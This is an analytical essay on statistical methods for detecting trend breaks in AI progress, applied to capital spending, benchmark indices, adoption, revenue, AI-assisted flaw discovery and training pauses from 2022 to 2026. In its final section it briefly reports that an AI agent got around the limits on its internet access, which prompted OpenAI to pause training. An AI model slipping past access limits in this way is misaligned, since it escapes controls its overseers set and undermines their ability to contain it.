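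The deadline should be the date on which P will fall below a level chosen in advance. Starting from 0.6 with a mean wait of 8 quarters, P falls below 20% after about 14 quarters and below 10% after about 21. For the link from capital spending to capabilities, a mean of 12 quarters is probably more accurate, since the likely lag is 25 months and detection adds about a year. That moves the 20% deadline to between 21 and 22 quarters. If no propagation has appeared by the deadline, the analyst records that and keeps the charts running. The analyst then treats any later downstream break as the start of a new inquiry, not as confirmation of the old prediction.

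### Match the response to the evidence

The analyst can take the first alarm as evidence of a trend break without treating it as proof. The false-alarm rates below use the charts from the start of this section, with eight-quarter windows.

| Evidence | Response | False alarm, independent charts | False alarm, if each later one follows half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | Investigate | once in 13 quarters | once in 13 quarters |
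| Two neighbouring stages, in order | Prepare | once in 110 quarters | once in 40 quarters |
| All three stages, in order | Treat as confirmed | once in 1,200 quarters | once in 160 quarters |

Investigating means looking for the shared causes above, checking for revisions and collecting data more often. Preparing means taking steps that are easy to reverse, such as drafting plans or building harder tests. Commitments that are hard to undo should wait for the third stage. Even then, "confirmed" means that a change has probably reached all three stages, and something other than the upstream break may still have caused it.

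Waiting makes the most sense when a response is costly and hard to reverse. With three charts, someone who acts on every alarm will act on a false one about every three years, and people may stop taking the monitor seriously. Waiting also gives time to see whether the change is broad or limited to tasks with checkable answers.

But waiting for a second stage to confirm the break often takes too long. The likely lag from a model's release to its use by firms is six months, while a capabilities chart with a threshold of 2 takes about a year to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Adoption may therefore have changed by the second alarm, so preparation that takes a year or more has to start at the first alarm to be ready in time.

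In many of these cases, preparing is worthwhile as long as P is above C/B, where C is the cost of preparing and B is the loss it would prevent if the break propagated. With p = 0.6 and a mean wait of 8 quarters, a measure that costs a fifth of the loss is worth starting at the first alarm and remains worthwhile through about 14 quarters of silence. A measure that costs half the loss stops being worthwhile after about three quarters.

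## Apply the procedure to the AI record, 2022 to 2026

Capital spending suits these tests better than any other AI series because companies report it every quarter under a fairly stable definition. The table shows the total cash that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on property and equipment, in billions of dollars, from their quarterly filings.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
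|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36 | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| 2023 | 34 | 34 | 37 | 43 |
| 2024 | 44 | 53 | 59 | 72 |
| 2025 | 72 | 88 | 97 | not used |

The fit stops in September 2025 so that a possible further acceleration in 2026 can't distort it. A straight line through the logarithms of these 15 figures leaves a sum of squared errors of 0.324. A joined trend with one break cuts that to 0.035 and lowers the BIC from −52 to −80. The best-fitting break date is early July 2023, with a 95% interval from late April to the end of September. Spending shrank by about 6% a year before the break and grew by about 63% a year after it.

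This date is much more precise than the ECI allows, but the size of the break is misleading. The four companies' spending had grown by about a third in 2021. Amazon then cut its spending from $64 billion in 2022 to $53 billion in 2023, as it built fewer warehouses. Part of the break is therefore the end of a slump that had little to do with AI. The totals also leave out leased data centres.

Spending may have sped up again in 2026. Fitzgerald puts spending for July to September 2026 at over $210 billion, up 84% in a year, which implies about $114 billion for the same quarter of 2025. The table has $97 billion for that quarter, so Fitzgerald probably counts leases too. On the table's measure, spending grew 65% over the year to September 2025. An increase in growth from 65% to 84% would be large, but some of it comes from higher component prices, and one annual growth rate can't show when a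 break happened.

### Chips and training runs

Nvidia's data-centre revenue also shows the 2023 break. It rose by only 14% over the year to April 2023, then went from $4.3 billion to $10.3 billion in a single quarter, May to July. Working capacity must have increased later, because chips take time to install. Outsiders can't see when each batch started running, so the break in installed computing power could have come at any time from summer 2023 to early 2024.

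An analyst could not date a break in the training compute of leading models. Few developers publish the figure, a handful of large runs set the trend, and summaries of the trend disagree. Globaia, a dashboard that compiles other organisations' data, gives growth of fivefold a year since 2020 in one place and a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, in another. With a baseline this uncertain, only a very large acceleration would be detectable.

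Evidence from individual models points to slower growth in compute, at least for pretraining. Transformer reports that each GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, but according to Epoch AI it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have required at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total.

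### Users, firms and revenue

OpenAI has mostly announced ChatGPT's weekly users at round numbers: 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. These figures imply that users grew 2.3-fold a year in the first interval, 4.8-fold in the second and 2.5-fold in the third. The 300 million announced in early December 2024 already fits the faster rate, so the upward break came between November 2023 and December 2024.

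Whether a downward break followed in 2025 depends on the scale. ChatGPT gained about 10 million users a month in the first stretch, 43 million in the second and 48 million in the third. In percentage terms growth slowed sharply after March 2025, but in users added per month it didn't slow. The count of weekly users also doesn't measure how much each person uses the product.

The US Census Bureau's survey of firms has a better sample but is even less useful for dating a trend break. It began asking about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they used it to produce goods or services. The share was 5.4% by February 2024 and almost 10% by August 2025. It rose by about a third of a percentage point a month at first and a quarter of a point a month afterwards, so there is no sign of acceleration. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover use in any business function,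 and the reported share rose by more than half. The old question has only about six months of data before the ECI's break in April 2024, and the new one has run for only a year.

Total revenue growth accelerates in every year for which Todd gives figures, partly because faster-growing Anthropic makes up a rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue grows three- to fourfold a year, with no trend break. Anthropic's growth may have a break in early 2026. Todd estimates that its revenue tripled in the first three months, an annualised rate of 81-fold, compared with earlier growth of about tenfold a year. He doubts that this can last because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many new customers.

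| Series | Candidate break | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies | July 2023 (April to September 2023) | −6% a year | +63% a year |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue | May to July 2023 | +14% a year | more than doubled in one quarter |
| Training compute | no date possible | – | – |
| ECI | April 2024 (March 2023 to August 2024) | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
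| ChatGPT weekly users | November 2023 to December 2024 | 2.3-fold a year | 4.8-fold a year |
| Firms' use, Census Bureau | no date possible | – | – |
| OpenAI revenue | none visible | 3- to 4-fold a year | 3- to 4-fold a year |
| Anthropic revenue | perhaps early 2026 | about 10-fold a year | tripled in one quarter |

### What drove the 2024 acceleration?

Investment spending turned an estimated nine months before the ECI did. The standard error on that gap is about six months, nearly all of it from the ECI, so the 95% interval runs from −3 to +21 months. The lag table gives 25 months as the likely lag from capital spending to a released model, which is outside the interval.

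That seems to be evidence against the idea that investment drove capability, but the 25-month gap is based on total spending in 2026, when much of the money goes into new buildings. The 2023 surge was mostly in chips, many of which could go into existing buildings. If that link takes 6 months instead of 15, the expected gap falls to 16 months, and a break in July 2023 would reach released models around November 2024. That date is inside the interval and close to the release of the first reasoning models in September 2024.

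So the timing doesn't rule out investment, but a step between investment and capability is missing. If more chips had raised capability in the usual way, through bigger pretraining runs, pretraining should have improved as the chips arrived. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reviews figures OpenAI has published on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve clearly only with GPT-5.3.

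On these figures, OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. That fits the second account, in which a new training method sped up capabilities without any break in training compute. But the series covers only one company and uses little held-out text, and OpenAI's models began splitting text into units differently with GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact.

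Under the second account, we also can't separate the effect of the new training method from that of using more computing power to produce answers, which Epoch AI dates to the same few months. Producing answers requires chips, so investment may have mattered there even if training runs didn't grow any faster.

Some of the acceleration may not come from reasoning. In Epoch AI's scores, the top score for a non-reasoning model rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year, compared with a long-run trend of 6 for such models. This is weak evidence, because it covers only nine months and the uncertainty intervals around single scores are several points wide.

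The third account, that capability and revenue drove investment, gets the order wrong for 2024 but fits 2023 rather well. ChatGPT came out seven months before the break in spending, and GPT-4 came out less than four months before it. GPT-4 was an unusually large step. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it led the ECI for roughly a year, and no model since has led for more than about three months. Companies could respond quickly because ordering chips takes much less time than building a data centre.

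If the 2024 acceleration had set off a second round of investment, spending growth should have risen again afterwards. It barely changed, from 59% in the year to September 2024 to 65% in the next. The 84% growth in 2026 may be the delayed response. Chip rental prices also suggest this. Todd reports that they had been falling by about 30% a year and then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, as one would expect if demand had started to drive supply.

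On balance, a new method is the best single explanation for the acceleration in 2024. The chips developers acquired in 2023 probably helped them use it, and the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is the most likely reason they had those chips. There is too little evidence to say how much of the acceleration would have happened without the extra spending.

### What each rule would have reported

The figures above are enough to run a CUSUM on quarterly growth in capital spending. The baseline is the five logarithmic growth rates up to June 2023, which have a mean of −0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.083. The chart is tuned to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

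| Quarter | Growth in logarithms | Standard deviations above baseline | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 0.099 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 0.149 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 0.177 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 0.108 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.206 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

With a threshold of 2, the chart signals on the figures for the last quarter of 2023. All four companies had published those figures by 1 February 2024, two months before the estimated break in the ECI. With a threshold of 5, the chart falls just short of the threshold in the autumn of 2024 and signals on 6 February 2025.

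The early alarm is less reliable than it looks. The baseline mean is estimated from only five observations and is uncertain by almost half a standard deviation, so false alarms would be much more frequent than the nominal once in 40 quarters. The baseline also uses hindsight, because it ends exactly where the later fit put the break. An analyst in 2023 might well have included 2021 in the baseline and waited longer for an alarm.

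Capabilities data could not have confirmed the alarm quickly. At the end of June 2024, the ECI would have been less than two points above its old trend, while frontier models scatter around their trend by 3.3 points. The gap would have reached twice that scatter around March 2025. Nobody was running such a chart at the time, and Epoch AI dated the break using data up to December 2025.

A simultaneity rule that required alarms for both inputs and capabilities within two quarters would therefore not have triggered at any point in 2024. It would have triggered in 2025 only if the analyst had chosen the higher threshold for spending. The two alarms would then have come in February and March 2025 and counted as simultaneous, even though the estimated breaks were nine months apart.

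A staggered rule with the first-alarm method would have triggered "investigate" in February 2024 and, with the ECI's signal, "prepare" in the spring of 2025, giving over a year of warning. The alarm would have been right that the pace had changed, whatever the cause. But an analyst who saw two alarms in the expected order would have concluded that spending had raised capability, and the evidence on pretraining suggests that this was at most half of the explanation.

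The adoption data add little in either case. The growth in ChatGPT's users was visible by December 2024, before the ECI could have signalled, but the date of the break in that growth is uncertain by more than a year. The survey of firms gave no signal, so the result of a rule that required signals from all three stages would depend on which adoption series the analyst chose.

### A second acceleration, inside Anthropic

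METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment at length. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

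The main public evidence is the benchmark index that Anthropic builds using the ECI's method. According to Globaia, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind that rise include three unreleased ones whose training finished between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the earlier rate of progress.

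Anthropic fitted a line of 13.6 points a year through its earlier frontier models and found Mythos 5.8 points above it. Growth since October 2025 exceeds the old rate by about 14 points a year, so a one-off jump at Mythos would explain roughly 40% of the excess. Opus 4.7, a weaker model that followed Mythos, was only one point above the line.

The speed-up also depends on the comparison group. It fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR added other companies' models. The lower figure could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and then caught up, but it could be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

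METR's most useful finding on staggered breaks is that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, a conclusion the team holds with confidence. October 2025 is 27 months after the break in capital spending, close to the 25 months expected from the lag table. Without METR's finding, an analyst working from public data might have concluded that the spending caused the acceleration, but the close match was apparently a coincidence.

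METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, as Infobae reports, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led 1% of the company's research work in March 2026 and 26% in August. That automation came too late to start an acceleration in October 2025, although AI assistance was already common then.

Much of this has to be taken on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Staff estimated their own productivity gain at up to twelvefold, but METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly in informal polls. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it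 was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the work.

The public measures can't yet show whether the capabilities trend has broken. METR's time horizon had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, so a monitor should treat later readings as missing. The ECI frontier stood at 174 in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, while extending the trend since September 2024 gives about 168. The six-point gap is nearly twice the usual scatter, but Epoch AI changed its scoring model on 4 November, and a single reading right after that change is a poor basis for an alarm.

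A rule that requires simultaneous breaks would have detected nothing, because training compute didn't speed up. A rule that allows the first break to appear in any chart would have detected the one in Anthropic's revenue in spring 2026, well before METR's assessment appeared. If capabilities did break from trend in October 2025, revenue followed three to six months later, in line with the lag table, but the public learned of the revenue break first.

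In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A monitor that tracked only full automation would also miss such a speed-up.

Data from 2027 should show whether AI progress sped up only once or is in a loop in which each gain produces the next. According to Globaia's summary of estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the present pace holds, and four to five years if progress feeds on itself. That is about 30 points on Anthropic's index in the first case and 60 to 75 in the second. A difference that large should start to show by the middle of the year.

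### From Claude Mythos to a surge in reported flaws

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software on its own. On 8 July, Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organisations had disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model's release. The old record was therefore below about 430, and a chart of monthly disclosures would have signalled at once with almost any threshold.

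This sequence is short and has a plausible mechanism, so it is easier to check than anything in the national accounts. METR's *Q* (2026) counts disclosures by project and marks those that credit AI. The rates below extend METR's counts to a full year.

| Project | 2025 | 2026 so far | Annualised change | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8-fold | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11-fold | 46% |
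| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8-fold | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5-fold | 1.3% |

The date of the break is less clear than its size. METR highlights January 2026 as a possible breakpoint, three months before the Mythos announcement. Annual totals can't show whether the break came in January, April or June. Epoch AI's monthly figures point to a date later than January, but they show when organisations published flaws. Microsoft, for example, releases fixes in monthly batches, some time after the flaws are found.

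The starting event is also debatable. The lag from the public announcement on 7 April to June is about two months. But Anthropic decided to use the model internally on 24 February, and partners in its Project Glasswing were using it to find bugs before the announcement, so the lag from first use could be twice as long. An analyst with monthly data and a one-month window would reject the match. An analyst applying the same rule to quarterly data would treat the two events as simultaneous, because both fall between April and June.

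It is unclear whether Mythos caused the surge. At cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used free programs, nearly half of the new flaws carry an AI credit, so AI clearly did much of the work there. Hardly any of Microsoft's new flaws carry one. Some of the uncredited flaws may still have been found with AI, but METR raises another possible explanation for the surge, that people spent far more on looking for flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos for finding and fixing them. Fear of such models may also have made companies search harder with ordinary tools.

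The evidence of acceleration in other kinds of discovery is mixed. METR found no acceleration in the chess engine Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, or in several other long records of software improvement. In combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, monthly preprints almost doubled between January and July 2026, though more papers need not mean more results. A general speed-up in research would probably have made Stockfish improve faster too. AI may instead be especially good at finding flaws, or money may have gone mainly to that task.

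Exploitation, the next step downstream, hasn't risen as sharply. The security firm VulnCheck, which METR quotes, recorded 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a published flaw, so six months of modest growth is weak evidence about whether a larger rise will follow. Faster fixing could also keep exploitation low permanently, in which case the trend break would never reach this step.

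More disclosures are likely whatever attackers do. OpenAI's restricted model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That equals almost a quarter of the Firefox flaws in METR's count for 2026. VulnCheck's figures for the second half of the year will be the first fair test of whether exploitation is catching up with disclosure.

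### The training pauses of August and September 2026

A monitor should also watch for downward breaks. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, and said it would resume only with further safeguards.

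These pauses affect how companies use inputs, not how much they spend on them. Capital spending rose by 84% in the same quarter, so the series that gave the first alarm in 2024 would not have shown the pauses. The right chart for detecting them would track active training compute at each company, but no outsider has the data for it.

The effect on capabilities should be small. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half an ECI point. Three months would be 3.5 points, roughly as far as a single frontier model typically falls from the trend. A pause that ends leaves a one-off delay, which is harder to detect than a lasting change in growth. Only an open-ended pause, or safety work that permanently slows each run, would change the slope of the trend.

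In the lag table, release comes 1 to 7 months after a finished run and 4 to 21 months after a run that had just begun. Most of any effect should therefore appear between December 2026 and July 2027, and the last of it by about June 2028. The effect would appear as a longer gap between one company's major releases, or as a new model that falls short of that company's own trend.

By the end of November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown at the frontier. Two unreleased Anthropic models finished training during the pauses, one in August to September and the other in September to October. In November the company released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 69.9% on a test of long programming tasks, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

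This is very weak evidence that the pauses had no effect. Almost none of the expected window had passed, so the chance of seeing nothing by then was close to 100% even if a slowdown was coming. The frontier is also the wrong measure for a pause at one company, because it records only the best model from any company. The lead in the ECI has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4, and if OpenAI falls behind, Anthropic or Google can keep the frontier rising. The right test uses OpenAI's own series. If its next two major models are on its earlier trend by July 2027, the pauses probably delayed it by no more than a few weeks.
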